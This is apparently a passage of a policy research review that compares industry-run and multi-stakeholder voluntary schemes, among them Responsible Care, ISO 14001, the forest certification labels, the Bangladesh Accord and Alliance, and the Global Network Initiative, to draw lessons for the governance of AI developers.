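Under the old system in Gujarat, the regulator had little trust in the audits, with good reason. It considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review. But the regulator dealt with these auditors every year, whereas voters and politicians have much less information when a company announces a voluntary scheme. The scheme may reassure them whether or not it improves anything.

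In a series of experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured their support for government regulation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter laws. The result for activists and officials is the most striking, since one might expect them to be harder to reassure than the average voter.

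Writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra suggested that companies may do more than the law requires to signal that they are dealing with the problem themselves and that costly regulation is unnecessary. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) similarly hypothesized that people stop asking for a law when they think the private sector is managing the problem adequately.

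The effect on demand for a law depends heavily on how many companies take part. The published article reports the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined, while a 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies did. If AI works the same way, one developer's safety framework would do little to weaken demand for a law, but a pledge signed by all the leading developers could weaken it considerably. Broad membership is normally an advantage for a voluntary scheme, but recruiting the last few companies could also reduce pressure for legislation.

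Whether such a scheme does more good than harm depends on the law it displaces:

net effect = harm the scheme averts − (fall in the chance of a law × extra harm the law would avert)

Suppose a scheme averts 10 units of harm, and a law would avert another 30. If the scheme lowers the chance of a law by 20 percentage points, the law's expected benefit falls by 6 units, leaving a net gain of 4. If it lowers the chance by 50 points, the expected benefit falls by 15, leaving a net loss of 5. A developer-only scheme that averts just 2 units would do net harm even with the 20-point reduction.

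The main results of Malhotra and colleagues concern what companies do and how many of them do it, so they leave open how much difference outsiders make. A respected campaign group on the board might well reassure people further, even if it had no power to improve the scheme. I think civil society groups therefore have good reason to settle their voting and publication rights before they let a company use their name.

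These experiments measured attitudes, and lower support for regulation doesn't always stop a law. They also dealt with environmental policy, which is far more familiar to most people than AI. Opinions about AI may therefore be easier to shift, or they may change so quickly after an accident that any reassurance from a voluntary scheme soon wears off.

### Who people want in charge of AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies regulated, and whether regulation was national or international. This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary the features at random to estimate how much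 each one affects people's choices.

Safety had by far the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely to choose one run by government instead of companies. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, those in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly favoured companies. Across all seven countries, people preferred government control of AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference about who controls AI in the workplace.

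Even policies run by companies scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale on average, so it would be hard to argue that the public flatly rejects self-regulation. But Lundgren and Tallberg offered only governments and companies as regulators, so we can't tell from their results whether people would prefer a scheme with independent assessors or civil society groups on its board. They also asked which policy people preferred, and someone can prefer government regulation without trusting a government's safety claims.

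Interviews address certification more directly, though they can't measure its effect. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that would summarise an AI system's performance. One interviewee expected approval by professionals to create trust, while another doubted that he could rely on something so specific. A third wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". The interviewees also distinguished trust in AI generally from trust in a label's information about one model. Some of the researchers' questions about end users raised the worry that technical figures would overwhelm or bore them.

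A conjoint experiment could directly test how certification affects public trust by varying whether the developer, an auditor it hired or an independent body had approved a model. To show whether trust depends on the certifier's credibility, it would also need to vary the certifier's record, for example by telling some participants that the certifier had missed serious faults. If people trusted a careless certifier as much as a careful one, developers would have little reason to pay for a demanding certificate.

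## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes with and without outside checks

Researchers can rarely assign companies to a voluntary programme at random, as they did in Gujarat and Bangladesh, so they usually compare companies that chose to join with companies that did not. Much of this work concerns two environmental programmes. Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry set up for itself, required no outside audit for about fifteen years and then introduced one. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, has used outside auditors since it began.

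### A programme without outside checks

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's accident hurt careful companies too.

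The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they prescribed activities and left the results to each company. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying an amount, so a company could respond by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership for persistent breaches but had never done so.

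There were still reasons to think the programme might work. Executives could embarrass a laggard in a closed meeting, members could come to share new norms, and cleaner companies could teach dirtier ones cheap ways to cut waste. King and Lenox expected all three to help the worst polluters most.

To find out, they used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and its members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then gave each facility a score:

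relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the facility's size and line of business

Companies were more likely to be members if their facilities were dirtier than their peers' by this measure, if they were large or well known, or if they were in a dirtier line of business. This partly matches what the theory of adverse selection predicts for a scheme without checks. The theory also predicts that careful members will leave, but King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join.

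Members also didn't catch up with non-members, and in the simplest analysis they reduced their relative emissions more slowly. In a second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox cautioned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse, but they were more confident that it hadn't improved them.

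The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme had a benefit that makes it look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

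### What members would have done anyway

Any comparison of this kind mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of the programme on its members + difference that would have existed without it

Selection bias is the second term. Suppose that non-members cut their pollution by 5 per cent a year, and consider two imaginary programmes that attract different kinds of company:

| Companies that join | Annual cut without the programme | Annual cut with it | True effect | Difference from non-members |
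|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that find pollution hard to cut | 1% | 3% | 2 points better | 2 points worse |
| Those already planning to clean up | 8% | 8% | None | 3 points better |

The programme for struggling companies looks harmful even though it tripled their rate of improvement, while the other looks successful although it changed nothing. A researcher can see the last column and the members' actual cuts, but not what those members would have done if they had stayed out.

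Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that nobody could predict which kind of company Responsible Care would attract. They also distrusted King and Lenox's second analysis because it depended on the few plants that had joined or left, and because it used plants' own reports of how their output had changed. Those reports could be inconsistent, as a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the figure as 0.8, 8 or 80.

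They looked for something that pushed a company towards joining without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. Economists call this an instrumental variable. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. But the pressure in New Jersey would give Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana.

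Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of plants with such pressure elsewhere in the company are in the programme, compared with 20 per cent of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 2 per cent more. If the pressure matters only because it leads companies to join, the extra 40 percentage points of membership must account for the extra pollution. Membership then raises pollution by 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 per cent. The argument fails if Dow learns how to cut waste in New Jersey and applies the lesson in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed there were no such spillovers, and tested statistically for signs that they were wrong.

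In their working paper, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members did not reduce their pollution per employee any more than comparable non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent, which would cancel out more than a year of the average plant's progress. In the version they published in 2013, which used a larger sample, the increase in total toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 per cent. The size of the harm depends on the method, but none of these average estimates shows a benefit from the programme.

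Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also concluded that companies with more trouble cutting pollution were more likely to join in this period. The simple comparison therefore made Responsible Care look worse than it was, as in the first row of the table, but the programme still compared badly after they corrected for this.

Selection also affects which industries have programmes at all. In a survey of American trade associations' environmental codes, Nash observes that the codes emerged only in industries the public considered untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Comparing such an industry with one that never needed a code would therefore be a misleading way to judge the code.

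### Fewer accidents and a better reputation

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again before outside certification. Using an instrumental variable, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. The gap between the two estimates makes the size of the benefit very uncertain, but even the smaller one implied savings of $180 million a year.

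One plausible reason the same programme would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Codes and workshops can help a company that wants to avoid explosions but does not know how, even without any threat of punishment. King and Lenox similarly expected members to share good practice when it was also in their private interest. If this explanation is right, a developer-only AI framework may work better against dangers to the developer, such as the theft of its models, than against harms that fall mainly on others.

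Responsible Care also seems to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the damage one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Outsiders may have learned something true about safety, or they may only have become easier to reassure. King and Lenox had worried about the second possibility. They argued that a fishermen's union has to protect the fish, while a trade association whose members share a reputation can work on public perception without fixing the underlying problem.

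Regulators may have responded to the label too. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are informative because, unlike other inspections, they aren't a response to a facility's current performance. But members were no less likely to be inspected overall. Some of the relief may have been deserved if regulators were rewarding a real reduction in accidents. But where a programme has no outside check, relaxing government inspections removes one of the few ways to discover that members aren't keeping their promises.

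### What certification added

The trade body, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced in 2002 that it would require independent certification. The original programme had lost much of its value as a label because government rules covered 75 per cent of its activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when a reporter asked about Lenox's findings that year, the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to meet security requirements verified by a third party.

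Certification began in 2005. Accredited audit firms visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its facilities. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The council also required members to disclose environmental information on its website.

This change offers a better test of outside checking than a comparison between two different programmes, because the same companies were in Responsible Care before and after it. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used a method called difference-in-differences on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010:

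effect of certification = change in members' emissions − change in non-members' emissions

Subtracting the non-members' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new federal rule. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Several methods gave this result, including one that corrected for companies' choice to join.

The raw data in an early draft of the study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) could have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion. After certification, the gap in average emissions between members' and non-members' facilities narrowed by 58,000 pounds, a highly significant change. But members had started with higher emissions. If one plant cuts its emissions from 200,000 pounds to 150,000 and another from 100,000 to 75,000, the gap narrows by 25,000 pounds even though both have cut by a quarter.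 When Vidovic and her co-authors compared rates of decline instead, members had done no better than non-members.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents either.

Certification may still have helped despite these results. The draft shows hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, though a deep recession at about that time was also changing factories' output, which affects emissions. The draft also counts members as certified from 2005, although some had until 2007 to finish their audits. And any company that began preparing after the 2002 announcement would have made some of its improvement too early to be counted in the comparison. Both timing problems would tend to hide a real effect.

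Still, certification might have done little because the auditors checked whether a company had a working management system, with goals and procedures for pursuing them, not whether its emissions were low. A company with modest goals and orderly paperwork could presumably pass. Under Gujarat's reformed system, by contrast, auditors measured chimney emissions, and a regulator could close the worst plants. Anthropic's annual outside review of its procedures is more like the chemical industry's certification than the Gujarat audits.

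### ISO 14001

The evidence on ISO 14001 is more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash examined how long about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act spent in breach of government rules. Certified facilities spent less time in breach than the researchers estimated they would have without joining. The analysis accounted for each facility's past compliance and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join. Screening at entry cannot explain the result, because even a company with a poor record may join if it sets up the required system.

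A companion study of pollution itself, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones in a sample of over 3,000. The title refers to ISO 14001's weak monitoring and sanctions, under which auditors visit facilities but the public doesn't see their findings.

If private audits improve conduct, fear of exposure can't fully explain the improvement. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits deter deliberate breaches, while the management system helps companies that break rules through ignorance or disorganisation. They had no direct evidence on how much each contributed.

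Other researchers have had mixed results. In their literature review, Vidovic and colleagues cite Toffel, who also found that certified facilities cut emissions more than others, and King and colleagues, who found that certification was a sign of effort but not of lower emissions. Vidovic and colleagues set aside several favourable early surveys, partly because the managers who reported the benefits had probably also decided to get certified.

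Certified companies also differ greatly in how they put the standard into practice. One factory may use its management system every day, while another with the same certificate maintains its system mainly for the auditor. The average effect across all certified facilities is therefore a poor guide to the effect at either one, and a customer can't tell them apart from the certificate alone.

Regulators seem to have understood this. Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine state and federal officials, who all regarded certification as a sign of some commitment. One, from Wisconsin, called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among programmes of its type, but added that very few regulators would give a certified facility an automatic pass.

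### Why the two sets of results differ

Researchers found improvements under ISO 14001 but not under the American Chemistry Council's certification, which was modelled on it. Selection may explain part of the difference. Facilities generally chose ISO 14001 certification for themselves, whereas every member of Responsible Care had to accept certification or leave. Companies that volunteer for an audit may have been about to improve anyway. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but no correction can fully account for a company's undisclosed plans.

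The studies also compare different things. Most facilities with an environmental management system never have it certified, according to *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements*. When a study compares ISO 14001 facilities with all others, the second group therefore includes both facilities with unaudited systems and facilities with no system, so any benefit could come from the system, the auditor or both. Members of Responsible Care already had codes and self-assessments before outside audits began in 2005, so studying that change comes closer to isolating the effect of auditing, although the council revised the management system at about the same time.

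Finally, Responsible Care brought in auditors only after the law covered three-quarters of the programme's original activities, so there may have been little left for certification to improve. An outside check on AI developers might achieve more if it covered duties that no law yet enforced.

The Responsible Care studies seem the better guide to what happens when a developer-only scheme hires auditors and changes little else, and they suggest that any benefit would be modest. The ISO 14001 studies still provide some evidence that auditing can help. Neither set of studies shows how well auditing results, with penalties attached, would work in a voluntary scheme.

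### Hired auditors and outsiders with power

It would be a mistake to treat any of this as a test of multi-stakeholder governance in the full sense. In both programmes, the outsiders who took part were mostly paid auditors:

| Scheme | Who shaped the rules | Who checked | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association | The company itself | Embarrassment among peers; an unused threat of expulsion |
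| Responsible Care from 2005 | The trade association | Accredited audit firms | Certification as a condition of membership |
| ISO 14001 | A standards body, with heavy input from multinational companies | Usually outside auditors, although companies may declare their own compliance | Weak sanctions |

None of these arrangements gave campaigners, workers or neighbours of the plants the power to block a weak rule or punish a breach. The disappointing results for Responsible Care and the better results for ISO 14001 therefore don't show whether such power would work or whether it is needed.

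King does think outside power matters. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He also lists impartial evaluation of compliance, often by third parties, and forums where members can negotiate new rules. This is his judgement about what successful programmes have in common, and it leaves open whether outside groups apply pressure better by helping to govern a programme or by remaining independent of it. King and Lenox likewise proposed, as a hypothesis they did not test, that "informed outsiders" such as government agencies, independent certifiers, campaign groups and the press should administer sanctions.

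A proper test would change who governs a scheme while keeping its audits the same. Suppose a trade association gave civil society groups half the votes on its rules in one region a few years before doing the same in another, and used the same auditors in both. Researchers could then compare changes in harm between the two regions, much as Vidovic and colleagues compared members with non-members. To separate the effect of votes from that of audits, they would also need schemes with one and not the other. Even then, the result might not hold elsewhere. In their later review, Potoski and Prakash note that the same programme can be effective in some jurisdictions and less so in others. Responsible Care itself varies from country to country, and *Voluntary Codes* reports that many national chemical associations don't make it a condition of membership.

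King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law made factories report their emissions whether or not they had joined. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. To repeat the study for AI, researchers would need a record of harms or dangerous failures that began before the scheme did and covered participating and non-participating developers on the same terms.

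## Industry-run and multi-stakeholder schemes compared within the same industry

In forestry, clothing and technology, some companies joined industry-run schemes, while others joined schemes in which outsiders had a vote. These competing schemes dealt with similar harms in the same years, so we can learn more about the value of outsiders' votes by comparing them than from the studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001. But the schemes also differed in ways other than who voted, and they kept influencing each other.

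### Two labels for timber

Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 because governments had not acted together against deforestation. Six years later, European forestry associations set up a more flexible rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). By 2019 the industry's label covered 320 million hectares and FSC's more than 200 million, according to Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*

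FSC divides its votes among environmental, social and economic chambers. PEFC gives votes to national bodies and international members, many of them close to the industry. FSC sets minimum requirements that apply in every country, while PEFC lets national bodies write their own standards and endorses those that meet its benchmark. A local standard may suit local forests better, but it may also require little more than companies already do.

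Both schemes use third-party auditors, but FSC has stricter rules on the auditors' independence. If FSC forests do better, the reason could be the voters, the rules or the auditors. Comparing schemes in Chile may help narrow down the reason, because the competing schemes there made much the same central promise.

### Three schemes in Chile

By the end of the twentieth century, Chile was losing natural forest mainly because companies were replacing it with pine and eucalyptus plantations. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) examines three schemes that aimed to stop this. The main forestry trade association and several semi-governmental agencies developed one of them, CERTFOR, a national label that PEFC later endorsed. Some other companies chose another, FSC certification.

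The Joint Solutions Project grew out of a campaign in which the group ForestEthics placed a 2002 advertisement in the New York Times urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber. The retailer Home Depot then helped bring environmental groups together with Chile's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. In 2003 the companies signed an agreement with ten of the groups not to clear natural forest on company land.

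All three schemes banned the conversion of natural forest to plantations and called for third-party monitoring. They differed more in how the rules came about. Heilmayr and Lambin call a scheme more "collaborative" if companies and environmental groups worked together to negotiate and adopt it instead of confronting each other.

FSC ranked highest. All sides negotiated its Chilean standard, and nearly all the companies it certified in its first five years in Chile had taken part in the negotiations. CERTFOR ranked lowest because its backers wanted to show that industry could regulate itself and left civil society out. The Joint Solutions Project ranked in between because it began with hostile publicity and ended with a jointly written promise. The ranking mainly reflects how the schemes were drafted, so it doesn't measure how much power outsiders had once a scheme was running.

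Heilmayr and Lambin used land-use maps from 1986, 2001 and 2011 to calculate how fast each property turned natural forest into plantation before and after 2001. They matched properties in each scheme with similar properties outside it, using features such as land quality and distance to markets, and compared how the two groups' rates changed. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find effective recipe for slowing deforestation* gives the same effects as percentages for properties in a single scheme, and Mongabay's *Market based conservation programs slow deforestation in Chile, study finds* (2016) adds the percentage for all participants together:

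| Properties in | Change in yearly conversion rate, in percentage points | Average cut in deforestation |
|---|---|---|
| FSC only | −0.87 (± 0.37) | 43 per cent |
| Joint Solutions Project only | −0.51 (± 0.30) | 20 per cent |
| CERTFOR only | Not statistically significant | 16 per cent |
| Any of the three | −0.34 (± 0.29) | About 14 per cent |

FSC did better than CERTFOR in every version of the analysis. Its lead over the Joint Solutions Project was less certain once the researchers allowed for similarities between neighbouring properties. The percentage reductions also overstate that lead, because FSC's is measured against a lower baseline. They imply that without the schemes, FSC properties would have converted about 2 per cent of their natural forest a year, and Joint Solutions properties about 2.5 per cent. In percentage points, FSC's effect was about 1.7 times as large as that of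 the Joint Solutions Project.

Dröge and colleagues cite the same study for a 13 per cent reduction under FSC, but that figure looks like the midpoint of the 2 to 23 per cent that Heilmayr and Lambin report for all three schemes pooled.

### What else could explain FSC's lead

Heilmayr and Lambin don't claim that collaboration caused the better results. They had only three schemes to compare, regardless of how many properties they measured, so their closing prediction that greater collaboration "is likely to improve" such schemes goes further than their evidence.

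The companies themselves may explain part of the difference. Those that chose FSC early had usually converted less forest, were willing to work with environmental groups, and wanted to sell their timber on its environmental merits. The method controls for differences between companies that stay constant over time, but if these companies had already decided to stop clearing forest when they joined, it would overstate FSC's effect.

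FSC was also stricter about past forest clearing. It restricted certification for plantations on land that had been natural forest before 1994, so companies that had recently cleared a lot of land had less to gain from joining.

Stanford's explanation is that negotiation produced strict but affordable rules, and that companies were more willing to follow them because they felt their interests had been considered. If that is right, it mattered that companies took part in the negotiations as well as environmentalists. It would also partly address AI developers' fear that outsiders will write unworkable rules, provided the developers take part in the drafting.

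The Joint Solutions Project was better than FSC at recruiting the companies that did the most damage. FSC's early members already had better records, as Potoski and Prakash would predict, whereas the campaigners targeted the companies they most wanted to change. High past conversion strongly predicted membership in the Project, and by 2007 its members owned 64 per cent of Chile's plantations. By the table's estimates, the Project would have saved more forest than FSC if it covered more than 1.7 times as much natural forest.

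All three schemes had promised to end conversion, but none did. Together they saved about 3,800 hectares, while the studied properties lost 124,000 hectares to conversion between 1986 and 2011. Heilmayr and Lambin note that the figures understate compliance because their later study period began in 2001, some years before the schemes were fully in place.

Joining several schemes generally didn't help either, and some properties in two schemes did worse than those in one. Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that the schemes may have interfered with each other. It may also be that the companies under the most pressure joined the most schemes.

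### Mexico and the wider record on forests

*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) applied a similar method to individual forest management units in Mexico, using data on each unit's deforestation, certification, logging permits and land characteristics. According to Dröge and colleagues' summary, FSC certification did not reduce deforestation there, so giving environmental and social groups a share of the votes doesn't guarantee less deforestation. The study compared certified forests with uncertified ones, so it doesn't show whether FSC is better than an industry-run label.

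Results from other countries are just as mixed. Dröge and colleagues cite studies that found less forest loss under FSC in Indonesia and the Brazilian Amazon, and others that found no benefit in Russia or the Peruvian Amazon. A Swedish study of both labels found that neither reduced forest degradation, which makes it an important counterexample to the findings from Chile.

Dröge and her co-authors studied more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and expected FSC to do better than PEFC. They found no significant link between forest loss and the extent of certification under either scheme. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer found a similar result for 2013 to 2023 in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*. Both studies used national totals, which can obscure a real improvement in the small part of a country's forest that is certified. Taylor and his co-authors accept that losses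 might have been larger without certification.

Conditions in Chile may have been unusually favourable for certification. The certified companies were themselves converting the forest, the rule specified exactly what they had to stop doing, and satellites could record whether they stopped. American retailers also cared whether they complied. Certification can do less where farmers or settlers outside the certified business clear the trees. An AI developer likewise controls its own training and releases, but many of its possible breaches would be harder to see than forest clearance.

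### Two responses to Rana Plaza

Auditors had checked two of the factories in the Rana Plaza building shortly before it collapsed in April 2013. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, recount that large cracks appeared the day before the collapse. The bank and shops on the lower floors stayed shut the next morning, but several thousand garment workers went in. They had no strong union to back them if they refused.

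Two schemes to make Bangladesh's garment factories safer followed within three months. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a contract between clothing brands, two international union federations and several Bangladeshi unions, with four labour rights groups as witnesses. A group of mainly American brands, led by Gap and Walmart, would not accept its legal obligations. They founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, the body whose suppliers Boudreau later studied. Donaghey and Reinecke interviewed 69 people about the two schemes between 2013 and 2015 and collected their records up to late 2016:

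| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | More than 200 | 29 |
| Governing body | Three brands and three unions, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | Four brands, three outside experts and an independent chair; also the head of the local manufacturers' association until July 2015 |
| Brands' binding duties | Pay fees, stay five years, keep buying from Bangladesh for two years, accept arbitration | Pay fees, stay at least two years |
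| Factories covered | 1,646 | 770, half of them shared with the Accord |
| Factories referred to an official panel as possible threats to life | 34 | 26 |
| Factories cut off for failing to make repairs or otherwise comply | 41 | 97 |

The industry-run Alliance suspended about one in eight of the factories it covered, and the Accord suspended one in 40. This suggests that industry-run schemes aren't always lenient, but the difference is hard to interpret. The Alliance may have been stricter, or its factories may have been slower to make repairs. The more effective scheme could even be the one with fewer suspensions, because factories may make repairs to avoid being suspended.

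The two schemes did much the same technical work. They agreed on common standards for structural, electrical and fire safety, based on Bangladesh's building code, and accepted each other's inspections at shared factories. Both published inspection reports, required repair plans and sent inspectors back to check the repairs. Donaghey and Reinecke don't compare how many repairs each scheme completed, so their study is no evidence that the unions' votes made buildings safer.

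They regard the absence of another major accident in the country's garment factories as the best sign that both schemes worked. That is encouraging, but it can't show which scheme contributed more, or how much was due to the government and the International Labour Organization, which were also trying to improve safety at the time.

### Workers who complained

The two schemes differed more clearly in how they protected workers who raised concerns. Under the Accord, a worker who believed a building was unsafe could refuse to enter it without being punished. The Alliance protected such a refusal only if there was an "imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life. A factory that retaliated lost the right to supply any Accord brand, while the Alliance let each member decide whether to keep buying from the factory.

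Union members at the Dress and Dismatic factory in Dhaka used an Accord inspection report to complain that the building was carrying too much weight. After the Accord made an unannounced visit, managers forced nine workers to resign. The Accord investigated for six months, then ordered the factory to reinstate the workers with back pay or lose its Accord customers. The factory complied in December 2015.

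The same procedure failed at BEO Apparel, a factory with about 1,000 workers. Managers sacked 48 people who had attended a meeting called by the Accord, then refused an order to rehire them. Accord negotiators saw union members being beaten with sticks and iron bars. The owner closed the factory two weeks later, so the workers lost their jobs despite the powerful sanction, although they received severance pay.

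Few workers could use the Accord's procedure easily. When Rana Plaza collapsed, only about 4 per cent of the factories in either scheme had a registered union, and by October 2016 the Accord had received 67 complaints, 24 of them from unions. The Alliance's telephone helpline gave many more people a way to report danger, though with weaker protection than the Accord offered. It received 98,580 calls in a little over two years. Only about a fifth of the issues raised concerned safety, but these included locked exits and cracked columns.

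The Alliance was also quicker to help workers whose factories closed. Its brands paid up to two months' wages from a common fund, often within days. The Accord demanded more money, but wanted employers to pay it after negotiating with workers. Of eight factories that shut without reopening or relocating, one had paid in full, three had paid less than the law required, and four cases were still open. Some of the Accord's union signatories told Donaghey and Reinecke that the Alliance handled this better.

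### The contract and the unions' seats

The Accord gave unions half the seats other than the chair's and bound brands by contract. The Alliance did neither, so comparing the two schemes can't separate the effect of union seats from the effect of binding contracts, though the cases give some idea of what each contributed.

The contract made it harder for brands to leave when the rules became burdensome. An Accord brand had promised to stay for five years, and unions could take it to arbitration that courts in its home country would enforce. The order to Dress and Dismatic had force because all the brands had agreed in advance to stop buying from a factory that defied it. Without that contract, union seats would have let the unions argue but given them little power over a brand that ignored them.

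The Accord's contract might have been weak if unions had not signed it. The Alliance's members also had a legally binding agreement, but it covered little beyond fees, and no worker representative had signed it. Donaghey and Reinecke cite an earlier lawsuit over Walmart's code of conduct for suppliers. Walmart told the court that the code existed to protect its reputation, so the workers had no standing to enforce it. The Accord gave unions the right to enforce its terms, and they had a reason to use that right.

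The unions had that right because they signed the contract, and would have had it without seats on the committee. Their seats let them raise questions about costs, such as who should pay for repairs, and put their criticism on record. The committee's minutes include complaints that brands were doing too little about unpaid compensation, but the payments remained slow. For enforcement, signing the contract probably helped the unions more than sitting on the committee. A civil society group negotiating with an AI developer might therefore gain more from an enforceable contract than from a seat on the developer's board.

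The Alliance's labour committee could advise but not vote, yet it still secured a change. The Alliance originally had no protection against retaliation, and added it nine months later at the committee's request. The committee was created because critics kept comparing the Alliance with the Accord. The Alliance may have accepted the request because it needed to look credible next to a stronger rival.

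### Privacy and free expression

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) deals with companies giving in to government demands for censorship or users' data, a harm that outsiders can rarely observe. GNI (2013) describes itself as bringing together companies, human rights and press freedom organisations, investors and academics. The Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, a group of phone operators and equipment makers, worked on the same issues but gave outsiders no vote.

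GNI has independent assessors review how its member companies handle such demands. Its board, which includes both company representatives and outsiders, then judges whether each company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles. A favourable judgement is some evidence of a company's procedures and intentions, but it does not measure how many users the company protected.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped create GNI in 2008 and resigned in October 2013, after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) acknowledged that it had benefited from sharing knowledge within GNI. That sharing depended on candour, and Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative* quotes the letter as saying that members expected companies to be frank about how far their systems could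 protect users.

The leaks convinced EFF that companies could not be frank, because the government had blocked them from sharing crucial information. EFF said it could therefore no longer sign joint statements. It also doubted that even an independent audit would uncover weaknesses that governments had created in secret.

EFF objected to a legal limit on what companies could disclose. More votes or a more honest assessor would not have removed that limit. Secrecy lowers p, the chance of detection, whatever the assessor's incentives. AI assessors could face the same problem if a developer does classified work for a government. They could at least say publicly which parts of the company they were not allowed to examine, so that nobody assumes those parts passed.

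The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, another outside member, left GNI in February 2016. Its *Why We’re Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) states that the centre believed in GNI's potential but had spent the past year urging it to become stronger. In the same week, GNI announced that seven telecoms companies had joined as observers. It is unclear from membership numbers alone whether GNI's influence was spreading or it had become too comfortable for companies.

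Neither departure shows that the Industry Dialogue protected users better. A fair comparison would require counting the improper demands each company received and resisted, but governments often keep those demands secret. The public also can't tell whether a company quietly refused an order or never received one.

### Rivals that copy each other

Competition probably improved the industry-run schemes in Chile and Bangladesh. Early outside reviews criticised CERTFOR's weak protection of natural forests, but its final standard clearly limited their conversion. Heilmayr and Lambin think FSC's presence may have helped. Arauco and CMPC, which had first backed CERTFOR as an alternative to FSC, later sought FSC certification too. Donaghey and Reinecke describe a "levelling up" in Bangladesh, in which the Alliance adopted several of the Accord's features to defend its credibility.

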